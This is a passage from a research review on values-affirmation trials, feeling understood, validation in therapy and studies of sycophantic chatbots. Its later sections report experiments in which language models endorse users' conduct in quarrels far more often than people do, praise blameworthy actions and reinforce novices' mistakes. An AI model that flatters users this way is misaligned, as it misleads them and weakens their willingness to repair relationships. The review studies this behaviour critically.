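African American pupils who wrote about their own values finished the term with higher grades in that subject than those in the comparison group. The difference was 0.26 points in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second, on a scale where a B is 3 and an A is 4. Of those who wrote about their values, 9% got a D or worse, compared with 20% of the comparison group. The exercise made no difference to white pupils' grades, so the gap between African American and white pupils shrank by about 40%.

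The researchers also tested whether the stereotype was less on pupils' minds. They asked pupils to complete words such as "_ACE", which can become "FACE" or "RACE". African American pupils who had done the exercise produced an average of 2.8 words related to the stereotype, out of a possible seven, compared with 3.3 among those who had not. This fits the theory, but pupils who produced fewer of these words did not generally get better grades. The researchers point out that they gave this test months after the exercise, which may have hidden a link.

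### Two years later

Cohen and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Processes in Self-Affirmation*, added a third group of pupils and followed all three to the end of eighth grade. Over the two years, the exercise raised African American pupils' average grades by 0.24 points, and by 0.41 among those who had started with low grades. Of these low-scoring pupils, 5% of those who did the exercise had to repeat a year or take remedial classes, compared with 18% of those who did not. Only 13 pupils in the whole sample had to do either, so these percentages represent very few children.

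Cohen and colleagues use a feedback loop to explain why an hour or so of writing in seventh grade still mattered in eighth. A pupil who worries does badly in the first test, which gives her more to worry about before the second. If the exercise makes her a little calmer at the start, she does slightly better, worries less and keeps doing better without further help. To test this, the researchers gave half of the pupils who had done the exercise two to four extra sessions in the second year. The extra sessions made no difference, as the researchers would expect if the early gains were sustaining themselves. According to Stanford Magazine, African American pupils who did the exercise were also more likely to enrol in college seven to nine years later.

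The follow-up included a survey of how well pupils felt they could fit in and succeed at school. Among African American pupils who did badly early in the year, those in the comparison group had lost confidence by the end of the year, while those who had done the exercise had not. But Cohen and colleagues found no statistical evidence that this difference explained the better grades. So even the most favourable trial doesn't show that pupils did better because they thought better of themselves.

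### Same setting, different result

In *An Effort to Close Achievement Gaps at Scale Through Self-Affirmation* (2016), Borman, Grigg and Hanselman tried the exercise with seventh-graders in 11 schools across a whole district. Grades improved among pupils from minorities that face negative stereotypes, but less than in Cohen's experiments.

The same researchers then repeated the trial in the same setting with the same procedures and found no effect (Hanselman, Rozek and colleagues, 2017, *New evidence on self-affirmation effects and theorized sources of heterogeneity*). The trial was large enough to rule out a benefit above 0.10 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. The difference between the two results was larger than chance would easily explain. The researchers checked the conditions that psychologists thought the exercise depends on, and none of them accounted for the difference.

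The exercise may have affected discipline more reliably than grades. In *A Replicable Identity-Based Intervention Reduces the Black-White Suspension Gap at Scale*, Borman, Pyne and colleagues describe two trials with more than 2,000 seventh-graders, also in 11 middle schools. The exercise reduced the gap in suspensions between Black and white pupils by about two thirds. These appear to be the same two cohorts, since the number of schools matches and the research teams overlap. If so, the second cohort had fewer suspensions without getting better grades.

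Other attempts to improve grades have failed. Protzko and Aronson found no effect in 2016, and Baker and colleagues found little evidence of one at a community college in 2019. A well-known success has also come into doubt. In 2010, a 15-minute exercise appeared to shrink the gap between men and women in a university physics course. *Can Short Psychological Interventions Affect Educational Performance* reanalyzes the original data and shows that the gap narrowed because the men did worse, with no improvement for women.

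Supporters of the exercise usually attribute failures to how researchers carried it out. In Protzko and Aronson's study, researchers rather than teachers gave out the instructions, so pupils may have realised that it was an experiment. In a Dutch trial by de Jong and colleagues, pupils of Turkish and Moroccan descent often wrote about religion, which may have reminded them of hostility towards Muslims. These explanations are plausible, but people proposed most of them after seeing the results. They also don't explain why the second district trial failed, since the same setting and procedures had already produced a gain.

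### The English trial

*A conceptual replication study of a self-affirmation intervention* (See, Morris and colleagues, 2022) looked at whether the exercise helps poorer pupils, because in England family income predicts school results better than ethnicity does. The study included 10,807 pupils aged 14 to 16 in 29 schools. They wrote at the start of the school year, before their mock exams and again before the summer exams, when the older pupils took their GCSEs, the national exams at 16.

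The analysis included 2,723 pupils who had qualified for free school meals in the previous six years. Among them, the exercise had an effect of 0.05 in the older year group and 0.04 in the younger one, whose pupils took their exams a year after the exercises ended. Among all pupils, the effects were −0.01 and 0.00, respectively. See and colleagues concluded that the exercise benefits disadvantaged pupils in England and is worth considering because it costs almost nothing.

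The evidence is weaker than this suggests. See and colleagues object to significance tests on principle and did not report any. With groups of this size, chance often produces differences of 0.05. A standard calculation for the two year groups combined gives a plausible range of about −0.03 to 0.12.

The older pupils who did the exercise also scored slightly lower in their GCSEs than the comparison group. They made more progress since primary school only because they had started further behind. A group that starts behind by chance usually catches up a little even without the exercise.

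See and colleagues also found that pupils who completed more of the exercises made more progress. This may be because pupils who are often absent complete fewer exercises and tend to do worse in exams anyway. An earlier English trial by Hadden and colleagues, with 562 pupils, found that the exercise narrowed the gap between richer and poorer pupils by 62%. As in the United States, the bigger trial, here by See and colleagues, found very little of the large effect reported in the smaller one.

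### Grades and well-being

*A meta-analysis of the effect of values affirmation on academic achievement* (Wu, Spreckelsen and Cohen, 2021) pooled 58 studies from real classrooms. *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (American Psychologist, 2025) covered 129 tests from 67 published articles and excluded people in clinical treatment.

| Outcome | Average effect |
| --- | --- |
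| Achievement of students under identity threat | 0.15 |
| Achievement of other students | 0.01 |
| How people see themselves | 0.32 |
| General well-being | 0.29 |
| Social well-being | 0.26 |
| Reduction in psychological barriers | 0.22 |

An effect of 0.15 would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Wu and colleagues found larger effects where threatened students were further behind than their background would predict, where schools had more money, and where teachers presented the exercise as ordinary classwork. In their account, money matters because a calmer student still needs good teaching to improve.

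The effects on well-being are roughly twice as large. One reason could be that people report their own well-being, and a person who has just written about why she loves her friends may describe her life more warmly for the next ten minutes. However, *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025) also found lasting benefits, and for psychological barriers the later effects were larger than the immediate ones. A brief lift in mood would not produce that pattern, although the later answers were presumably self-reports too.

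Publication bias is another possible reason, since the analysis used only published articles. Researchers usually report a large, publicly funded school trial whatever the result, but they may never publish a small survey that shows no effect. When Niveau and colleagues corrected for missing studies of self-esteem programmes, the average effect fell by about a quarter. A similar fall here would still leave every well-being effect above 0.15.

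Part of the difference is probably real, because what the exercise targets is closer to how people see themselves than to an exam result months later, which also depends on teaching, ability and revision. Orth and Robins report an effect of 0.08 for self-esteem on achievement. With an effect of that size, a gain of 0.32 in how students see themselves would raise achievement by only about 0.03, too little for any of these school trials to detect.

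The average effect in a meta-analysis can depend heavily on which outcomes it includes. *Effectiveness of Self-Affirmation Interventions in Educational Settings*, another meta-analysis, covers 144 studies with 36,419 participants and reports an average effect of 0.41, but its conclusions are about attitudes and behaviour in general. A reader who took 0.41 as the effect on grades would expect nearly three times the effect that Wu and colleagues found even for threatened students.

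Steele's theory also fits the well-being results less well than it first appears. If the exercise works by protecting people from a threat, it should do little for people who don't face one, as the figures for grades suggest. Yet the well-being analysis covered the general population and found effects of up to 0.32. Either most of these people felt threatened in some way, the studies overstate the benefit, or writing about values also works in some other way. The researchers call for rethinking the theory.

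Recent trials show why the comparison group matters. Shillington, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of a self-affirmation intervention on the mental and social health*, asked minority students in science and engineering to write about either their values or a neutral topic. Those who wrote about their values felt a stronger sense of belonging than those who wrote about a neutral topic. But both groups became less lonely, so the fall in loneliness is not evidence that the exercise works.

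The exercise may even do harm. *Sustaining the integrity of the threatened self* describes a trial with people applying for social assistance in the Netherlands. Among those who had held a paid job in the previous two years, the exercise increased negative feelings of self-worth by 1.1 standard deviations. They also did better on tests of thinking. The researchers suspect that writing about their values reminded them of the working life they had lost. Of the many subgroup comparisons, only these two remained significant after the researchers corrected for how many they had made.

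### Two American trials still to report

Larger American trials could settle whether the exercise improves grades. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, is funding a replication with about 16,164 Black and Latino seventh-graders in 80 schools. The pupils do four exercises over the school year, and the researchers compare schools with different racial mixes, one of the conditions that might explain why earlier results disagreed. The grant runs until March 2027, and in March 2026 the institute's *National Replication Study of the Effects of Self-Affirmation* (2022) listed no results.

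An earlier trial, *Reducing Achievement Gaps at Scale Through a Brief Self-Affirmation Intervention* (2018), planned to include about 9,600 pupils in 48 schools. Its grant ended in June 2024, but the institute's page for it still listed no findings in October 2026.

### Questions from an assistant

An assistant that asks a user what she cares about makes no claim about her, so the question can't flatter her. The assistant also doesn't need to know how able she is or whether she was right in a quarrel. But the benefit is probably modest. Evidence from schools suggests the exercise would do almost nothing for most students' marks, and an assistant usually doesn't know which users face identity threat.

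How much of the writing an assistant does also matters. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) tested this with a related exercise, gratitude writing. The 401 participants spent at least 15 minutes writing either a letter to someone they appreciated or a reflection on the good things in their lives. GPT-4o helped some of them by asking a question when they had stopped typing for 20 seconds, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby. For the others, it suggested the next words after a one-second pause, and they could press a key to accept them.

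Satisfaction with life, gratitude and positive feelings rose in all four groups, but so did negative feelings. Everyone wrote about gratitude with help from the AI, so the experiment can't show that the AI improved on writing alone, or that the writing caused the changes.

The AI's questions did not clearly help people more than its suggested text. People who received suggested text rated the system as easier to use. Their balance of positive over negative feelings also improved by about one point on a scale from −24 to 24, while it stayed the same or fell slightly for people who received questions. But those who received questions were more likely to feel that the text was their own, and 12% of them mentioned that the AI had made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of the others. Among people who received suggested text, those who accepted more of it felt less ownership of what they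 had written, but their well-being improved no more or less than that of people who accepted less.

The questions might have done better if the assistant had worked properly. About one in six people in that group said it was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared. The experiment also measured well-being straight after the writing, so we don't know whether people who found their own words benefited for longer. Developers who trained the assistant on users' ratings alone would have chosen suggested text, and this experiment doesn't show that they would have been wrong.

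For the student who failed her statistics exam, the choice of value could matter as much as the kind of help. She had told the chatbot that loyalty mattered to her, but she had just shouted at a friend. Writing about loyalty could remind her of that, much as the Dutch exercise may have reminded people of their lost jobs. Pupils in the school trials chose from a list of values. An assistant could similarly ask what else matters to her and let her pick something unrelated to the exam or the quarrel.

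Two features of the school exercise would be hard for an AI assistant to copy. Researchers kept its purpose from teachers and pupils because they believe it works less well when people know. An assistant that hid the exercise's purpose from a user would be manipulating her, even if the aim was to help her, but an honest explanation might weaken the effect. The pupils also sealed their work in an envelope, and no teacher commented on it. An assistant normally replies, and if it tells the user her values are beautiful, she is receiving praise again. It could instead ask what she might do this week for the person or activity she wrote about.

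## Feeling understood by another person

In the school trials of values affirmation, nobody replied to what the pupils wrote. In everyday life, affirmation usually comes from someone else, and it may help most when it shows that they understand. People who feel understood by a partner tend to have slightly higher well-being years later, and in experiments, people who felt understood became more willing to admit that they might be wrong. But friends who spend hours being understanding about each other's problems may become more depressed.

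### Perceived responsiveness

Reis, Clark and Holmes (2004) defined perceived responsiveness as a person's sense that someone else understands, values and cares about them. *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science* (Reis, 2007) describes a responsive partner as someone who knows what matters about the person, sees value in their qualities and hopes, and will help when they need it.

The definition refers to what people perceive because a partner's good opinion seems to help them little unless they notice it. Reis and Carmichael asked spouses how they saw each other and how they thought the other saw them. These guesses were fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.65. People whose spouses thought well of them were happier with the relationship, but this link became much weaker and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people thought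 their spouses regarded them.

*Does Partner Responsiveness Predict Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-being?* (Selcuk, Gunaydin and colleagues, 2016) used a national survey to follow 2,348 Americans who stayed married to the same person for about ten years. Participants rated their spouse's responsiveness, meaning how much the spouse cared about them, appreciated them and understood how they felt about things. The researchers measured how pleasant people's lives felt separately from their sense of purpose, growth and self-acceptance. The table gives the difference in well-being, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more responsiveness.

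| When the survey measured well-being | Mood and life satisfaction | Purpose, growth and self-acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the same time | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| At the same time, allowing for other factors | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Ten years later, allowing for earlier well-being of the same kind | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Ten years later, allowing for other factors as well | 0.03 (could be zero) | 0.06 |

The other factors included personality and how responsive people found their family and friends. Most of the link at any one time therefore seems to come from something other than the spouse, such as a cheerful person's tendency to rate everything favorably. Selcuk and colleagues argue that the remaining effect still matters because a spouse can have it every day. They found a possible mechanism in telephone diaries that 555 of the participants kept for eight days. People with more responsive spouses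 became less upset on stressful days, and this difference accounted for 11% of the link with later well-being.

*Perceived Partner Responsiveness and Depression* (Urganci, 2021) used the same survey and found that people who saw their partners as more responsive later had fewer symptoms of depression. *Perceived Partner Responsiveness, Daily Negative Affect Reactivity, and All-Cause Mortality* (Stanton, Selcuk and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,208 of the survey's participants for 20 years, during which 100 died. Responsiveness did not directly predict who died. People who came to see their partners as less responsive reacted more strongly to daily stress, and stronger reactions predicted a higher risk of death, but this indirect effect was barely distinguishable from zero. All three papers draw on one survey, so they do not replicate each other.

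Vowels and Carnelley's *Partner Support and Goal Outcomes* provides broader evidence from 36 samples with 10,130 people. Support from a partner had a correlation of 0.25 with people's confidence, commitment and progress in pursuing their goals. Support included practical help, so the correlation is not for feeling understood alone.

### Admitting that one could be wrong

In 2018, Reis and colleagues reported that feeling understood makes people more intellectually humble, meaning more likely to recognise the limits of their knowledge and that their beliefs could be wrong. Critics of affirmation worry that it has the opposite effect and makes people too sure of themselves. Reis describes the three experiments and diary study in Science Trends' *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*.

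The researchers used two methods to make people feel more or less understood. In one, some people wrote about a time when someone close to them had been responsive, and others wrote about an unresponsive person. In the other, some people listed two kind things that their partner had done in the past week, which is easy. Others had to list ten, which is so hard that they may start to doubt whether their partner appreciates them.

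In one experiment, students who felt more understood rated themselves less flatteringly against the average student on 23 traits, such as "imaginative". In another, adults who felt more understood claimed less responsibility for 26 household jobs. In the third, people saw the correct answers to 13 trivia questions and said what they would have answered without seeing them. Those who felt more understood were less likely to suggest that they had known the answers all along. In a two-week diary study, students were also more open to opposing views on days when they felt understood and appreciated.

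Reis reports the direction of these effects but not their size. The experiments he describes compare responsive partners with unresponsive ones, so some of the difference may come from people who felt unappreciated and talked themselves up to compensate. This would fit Reis's explanation that people have less need to inflate their abilities when they feel accepted. A self-esteem questionnaire could miss this benefit or even record it as a loss, because people who stop claiming to be better than average describe themselves less favourably.

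Later studies are consistent with this but did not test cause and effect. In *Conversations for Change* (Thorson, Beck and colleagues, 2023), 937 people had four weekly guided conversations with someone new. Those who felt warmer towards their partners became more intellectually humble. *A Tri-Factor Model of Relationship-Specific Intellectual Humility* (Davis, Lemay and colleagues, 2025) found among 498 people that the same person can be humble with one partner and stubborn with another. People were humbler in relationships where they felt respect, care and safety.

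### Self-esteem as a gauge of acceptance

The American psychologist Mark Leary originated the theory that self-esteem is a gauge of acceptance. In *Making Sense of Self-Esteem* (1999), he proposes that when people notice signs of rejection, their self-esteem falls, which motivates them to try to win back acceptance. On this view, people who seem to want self-esteem really want to avoid rejection.

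In an experiment Leary and colleagues published in 1995, some people learned they would be left out of a group. They felt worse about themselves if they believed the other members had chosen to exclude them, but not if they believed the choice was random. They were left out either way, so the others' opinion caused the hurt.

If Leary is right, the student who shouted at her friend feels bad about herself partly because she may lose the friend, and a chatbot that cheers her up by telling her she was right removes a useful warning. But the gauge can also read too low, as it did for the people with low self-esteem who underestimated how much strangers had liked them. Someone in that position would benefit from hearing that they were liked, but only from somebody who knows it's true.

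Harris and Orth (2020), in *The Link between Self-Esteem and Social Relationships*, pooled long-term studies and found that better relationships predicted higher self-esteem later, in line with the theory, and that higher self-esteem also predicted better relationships later. They describe this as a positive feedback loop at every stage of life. A person who feels accepted may approach others more confidently and so become better liked. Raising self-esteem directly might then bring a little real acceptance, although these studies, like the rest of the long-term research on self-esteem, can't rule out unmeasured causes.

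### Experiments on validation of feelings

Perceived responsiveness builds up over years, but a single reply can validate a feeling. In an experiment by Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011), people did a stressful task and said how they felt. An experimenter told some of them that their feelings were understandable and dismissed the feelings of others. Those who were validated had less negative emotion and less physical arousal. Linton and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in pain, and those who received validation were more satisfied and tolerated more pain.

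A study that compares validation with dismissal cannot show whether validation helped or dismissal hurt. Perhaps people gain little from hearing that their stress is understandable, but react badly when told they have no reason to be stressed. *The power of invalidating communication* (Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, 2016) supports the idea that dismissal hurts. It found that people who received invalidating feedback showed emotional, physical and social signs of feeling threatened. An assistant might therefore do most of the good by not dismissing what a user feels.

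*The power of validation in helping people stay positive*, from Ohio State News, describes an Ohio State University study of what happens when people's anger is validated. Students spent five minutes thinking and writing about a time they had been intensely angry, then told an experimenter about it. Their stories included thefts, unfaithful partners and trouble with roommates. The experimenter validated or invalidated their anger at random, and validation helped them keep a more positive mood.

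The experimenters' scripts mixed validation that leaves open who was at fault ("I understand you feel angry") with validation that comes close to saying the roommate behaved badly ("Of course you'd be angry about that"). Anger is harder than sadness to validate without taking sides, because an angry person usually believes someone has wronged her.

### Validation and the demand for change

Therapists who practise dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) face this difficulty with every client. The American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed DBT for people who were repeatedly suicidal, many of whom had borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by intense emotions and unstable relationships. According to the theory behind DBT, these clients often grew up around people who dismissed their feelings. When a therapist pushed them to change, they felt dismissed again and became upset or left,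 but when a therapist only accepted them, they were left with lives they found unbearable.

DBT therapists therefore explain why a client's reaction makes sense, then work with her on a different one. Linehan's rule is to validate only what is valid. A client may cut herself because it relieves overwhelming distress. The therapist can say that wanting relief is understandable, and that cutting makes sense given what the client has learned, without saying that it is a good way to get relief. Linehan also distinguishes a reaction that is understandable because of someone's past from one that fits the present facts. A woman whose parents often lied to her may be suspicious when her husband comes home late, but her suspicion does not mean he is lying.

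A reply of this kind to the student could acknowledge that criticism is hard to hear on the day of a failed exam, then ask what she wants to say to her friend tomorrow. DBT therapists also avoid treating clients as too fragile for an honest answer, which would itself be invalidating.

In 2002, Linehan and colleagues published a small trial of 23 women with borderline personality disorder who were dependent on opioids. Eleven received full DBT, and 12 received DBT's validation without its methods for producing change, along with a 12-step programme. All 12 women in the validation group stayed for the full year, compared with seven of the 11 in DBT. But opioid use in the validation group rose again during the last four months, while the women in DBT kept their reductions. Four months after treatment, the two groups had similar results on drug tests. The trial is a rare test of validation with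 and without a push to change. It suggests that validation is better at keeping people in treatment than at changing what they do, but only tentatively, because the trial was so small and the 12-step programme also asks people to change.

### Therapists who think well of their clients

Carl Rogers, another American psychologist, put more faith in acceptance. He argued in 1957 that therapists help through empathy, genuineness and positive regard, a warm acceptance of the client as a person. Farber, Suzuki and Lynch tested the effect of positive regard in a 2018 meta-analysis of 64 studies. *Psychotherapy Relationships That Work III* (Norcross and Lambert, 2018) introduces their paper as one of 16 on the relationship between therapist and client. Clients did better when their therapists showed more warmth and regard (ISSUP, *Effectiveness Bank Analysis*, 2018). The average effect was 0.28,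 equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14.

This does not show that the therapists' regard caused clients to improve. A client who is improving is easier to like, and she may rate her therapist more warmly because she feels better. Friendly, motivated clients may also both win their therapists' regard and recover faster. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, list the evidence needed to establish a cause. The therapist's regard should come before the improvement, more regard should bring more improvement, and nothing else should explain both. They also ask for supporting experiments and a sound theory, and they judge that no ingredient of therapy yet meets all these conditions.

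Outcomes are more strongly linked to the alliance, which combines the bond between therapist and client with their agreement on goals and how to reach them. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 studies and found a correlation of 0.28, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.58, twice the figure for positive regard. This too is only a correlation, but it gives no reason to think that warmth is what a client needs most.

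### Friends who keep returning to a problem

Most people take their troubles to friends, who aren't trained to know when to stop. In *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*, Rose (2002) asked 608 pupils in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth grades about co-rumination, Rose's term for discussing problems with friends at length, going back over them, speculating about them and dwelling on bad feelings. Pupils who did this more had closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. According to a summary of Rose's findings in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships* (Calmes and Roberts, 2008), co-rumination helped explain why girls were both more satisfied with their friendships than boys and more distressed.

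Unhappy children have more problems to discuss, so their distress could come before the co-rumination. In 2007, Rose, Carlson and Waller followed 813 pupils over a school year and found effects in both directions. Children who were more depressed or anxious in the autumn co-ruminated more by the spring. Girls who co-ruminated more in the autumn became more depressed and anxious by the spring, but boys did not. Both girls and boys who co-ruminated more developed closer friendships.

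A girl who spends every evening discussing a quarrel with a friend may feel that the friend understands her perfectly, and she may be right. She would score high on perceived responsiveness and rate the conversations highly. The harm would show up months later, and only if someone also measured her symptoms. Training an assistant on users' approval would reward it for the same kind of conversation, which it could continue at any hour.

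### Reassurance that people doubt

Reassurance can also fail because the listener does not believe it. Edward Lemay and Margaret Clark studied people who tell a partner or close friend about their insecurities. In their account, someone who has done this may conclude that the other person now sees her as fragile and is choosing words carefully. When her partner later says something kind, she suspects it is only tact. She still feels insecure and confides again, which gives her even more reason to doubt the next reassurance. YourTango's *Why Confessing Your Insecurities To Your Partner Can Actually Hurt Your Relationship* adds that these people misjudge what others think of them.

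Under this explanation, praise can fail even when it is close to what people believe about themselves, because the person giving it has an obvious motive to be nice. Reis also cites research in which insecure people overlooked or dismissed their partners' warmth. The people who ask for reassurance most often may therefore get the least from it, and a partner who responds with stronger compliments could make the doubt worse. If Lemay and Clark are right, praise from a partner who sometimes disagrees is more convincing, because it is less likely to be mere tact.

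### Understanding without agreeing

People can feel understood by someone who disagrees with them. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, a review of research on persuasion, describes experiments in which people talk about their opinions to a listener. Some listeners are attentive, ask questions and try to understand, which they can do without endorsing the speaker's opinions, while others listen less well. According to the review, good listening can make speakers less anxious and defensive, and more open-minded about their own views.

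Comforting a friend seems to work in a similar way. Xi Tian and colleagues argue that a comforter can offer advice or simply listen, as long as the friend feels validated (reported in Reynolds, 2020, *When a friend is upset, validating their feelings could be the best way*).

The research on affirmation between people therefore mostly supports understanding people and validating their feelings. It gives little support to telling people that they acted well, but much of it cannot separate these. *What Does It Mean to Be Responsive to a Partner's Sexual Needs?* defines perceived responsiveness as including a partner's validation of one's "abilities and opinions", which is close to praise and agreement. The standard questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "My partner understands me", according to *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults*. A husband who agrees with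 everything his wife says might score as well as one who understands her but disagrees with her. Positive regard in therapy likewise combines warmth, liking and affirmation.

To separate the effects of validation and endorsement, researchers could ask people to describe a recent quarrel, then randomly vary whether the reply validates their feelings and whether it says they were in the right. A week later, they could check who had made up. The experiments on anger and stress varied only validation, and some of their validating replies also hinted at endorsement. Validation and endorsement are just as easy to confuse in a conversation with a chatbot, and it is also uncertain whether feeling understood brings the same benefits there.

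## One conversation with an affirming chatbot

In the best-known recent randomised experiments, people whose chatbot told them they had behaved well in a quarrel felt less need to apologise than people whose chatbot told them they had behaved badly. A single conversation with an affirming chatbot had smaller effects, or none, when researchers compared it with talking to a neutral chatbot or to no chatbot.

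### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with people. The models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice, mostly from the website Reddit. The human answers were popular Reddit replies or came from professional advice columnists. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly declined to endorse it, or took no clear position. The researchers calculated an endorsement rate from the clear answers only:

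endorsement rate = endorsing answers / (endorsing answers + non-endorsing answers)

According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more" often than people did. This figure is a gap in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm someone's view. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives the rate for each model. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of their clear answers, while the models averaged about 87%, ranging from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for DeepSeek-V3. The gap is therefore about 48 points, and the models' rate was more than twice the human rate.

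The rate excludes answers that took no clear position, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. Across all answers, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time and people 12%, though two of the models did so about as often as people or less often. The models and people differed more in how often they explicitly declined to endorse the action, which people did in 19% of their answers and the models in only 3%.

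The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. They chose only posts whose top comment blamed the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

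Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human standard in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to Science published in July 2026. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's argument that popular online comments may not reflect real conversations, in which people flatter each other too. In a reply with the same title as the letter, Cheng and colleagues said they had compared AI assistants with outsiders because users often see an assistant as a neutral outsider. Paid online workers had given similar verdicts, but Cheng and colleagues accepted that nobody knows how close friends would compare.

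Meng's objection is somewhat persuasive. A stranger on Reddit loses nothing by calling someone selfish, and a friend would probably be gentler, so an assistant's replies may be closer to a friend's than to a Reddit stranger's.

One test avoids the problem by not using a human standard. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 quarrels, each written once from each side. With no special instructions, the model told both parties that they were not at fault in 25% of the quarrels. That share fell only to 19% when the researchers told the model to put accuracy before agreement, and rose to 63% when they told it to agree with users as much as possible. Sometimes neither party is at fault, so a few of these paired judgments may be correct.

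The models in the Science paper date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages about decisions to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. They measured whether a model mostly argued for what the user was already inclined to do, which is a milder form of sycophancy than telling someone that they behaved well.

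### Performance

The older research gave little reason to expect that affirmation would improve people's work. A chatbot that agrees with everything could also make their work worse by leaving mistakes uncorrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked novices to find faults in machine-learning programs with an assistant's help. Novices with a highly sycophantic assistant did poorly. It reinforced their misconceptions and they relied on it too much, but most didn't notice the sycophancy. A student who is new to statistics would be just as vulnerable to this, because she doesn't yet know which of her ideas are wrong.

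Batista and Griffiths studied a related problem in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets of their own. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers in increasing order" may propose only such sets. Each one fits, so she never learns that the rule is just "increasing order". According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the experiment shows that using AI may strengthen this tendency to look only for confirmation.

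Ordinary assistants also give people useful information, and Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether this outweighs the flattery. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then either chose straight away or talked for about three minutes to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before choosing.

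The chatbot was sycophantic, in that an average of 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's first leaning. Even so, on problems with a correct answer, people were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations after talking to it than after no conversation. Across all 30 decisions, it also tended to move people away from their first leanings, and it narrowed the gap between those who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

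Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version told to help people feel confident in their leaning. This version narrowed the gap less, and its effect was not clearly different from having no conversation. Sycophancy therefore pushed people in the direction critics fear, but the information in the replies was enough to offset it. This is encouraging for everyday decisions, but it may not carry over to a quarrel, where the user has behaviour to defend and the chatbot has heard only one side.

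Sycophantic feedback had no clear effect on the quality of people's writing. Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to write two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour. Each person revised both emails after feedback from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, one that put accuracy first, one that was mildly sycophantic, and one that was extremely sycophantic. Another language model graded the emails from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.30 points on average after revision, and the final scores did not differ significantly between versions.

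People who had the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with seven to nine for the others, so they may have accepted more suggestions. But its advantage in quality over the ordinary model could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.18 points, and the upper end is more than half the average improvement. The emails were also easy to write, so even a flattering assistant might have caught most of their problems.

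### Quarrels

Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. They preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Reddit users had blamed the writer in each case, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a version that agreed with the Reddit users. They then wrote a message to the other person in the story and rated how much they were in the right and how much they should make amends.

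In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as the opposite. Ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations, endorsed users about as often as the affirming version did.

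The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with endorsement than with disapproval. All the scales have about seven points, and every difference is statistically significant.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, named source varied (801) | Own quarrel (800) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Should make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
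| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, presumably because they already had a view of what had happened. The percentages in the paper imply that the average rating for making amends was roughly 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after endorsement, so even people whose behaviour the chatbot had endorsed leaned slightly towards making amends.

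People also apologised or admitted fault less often in their messages to the other person after endorsement (50% of messages) than after disapproval (75%). In the live conversations, the affirming chatbot rarely raised the other person's point of view, and the researchers suggest this could explain the results.

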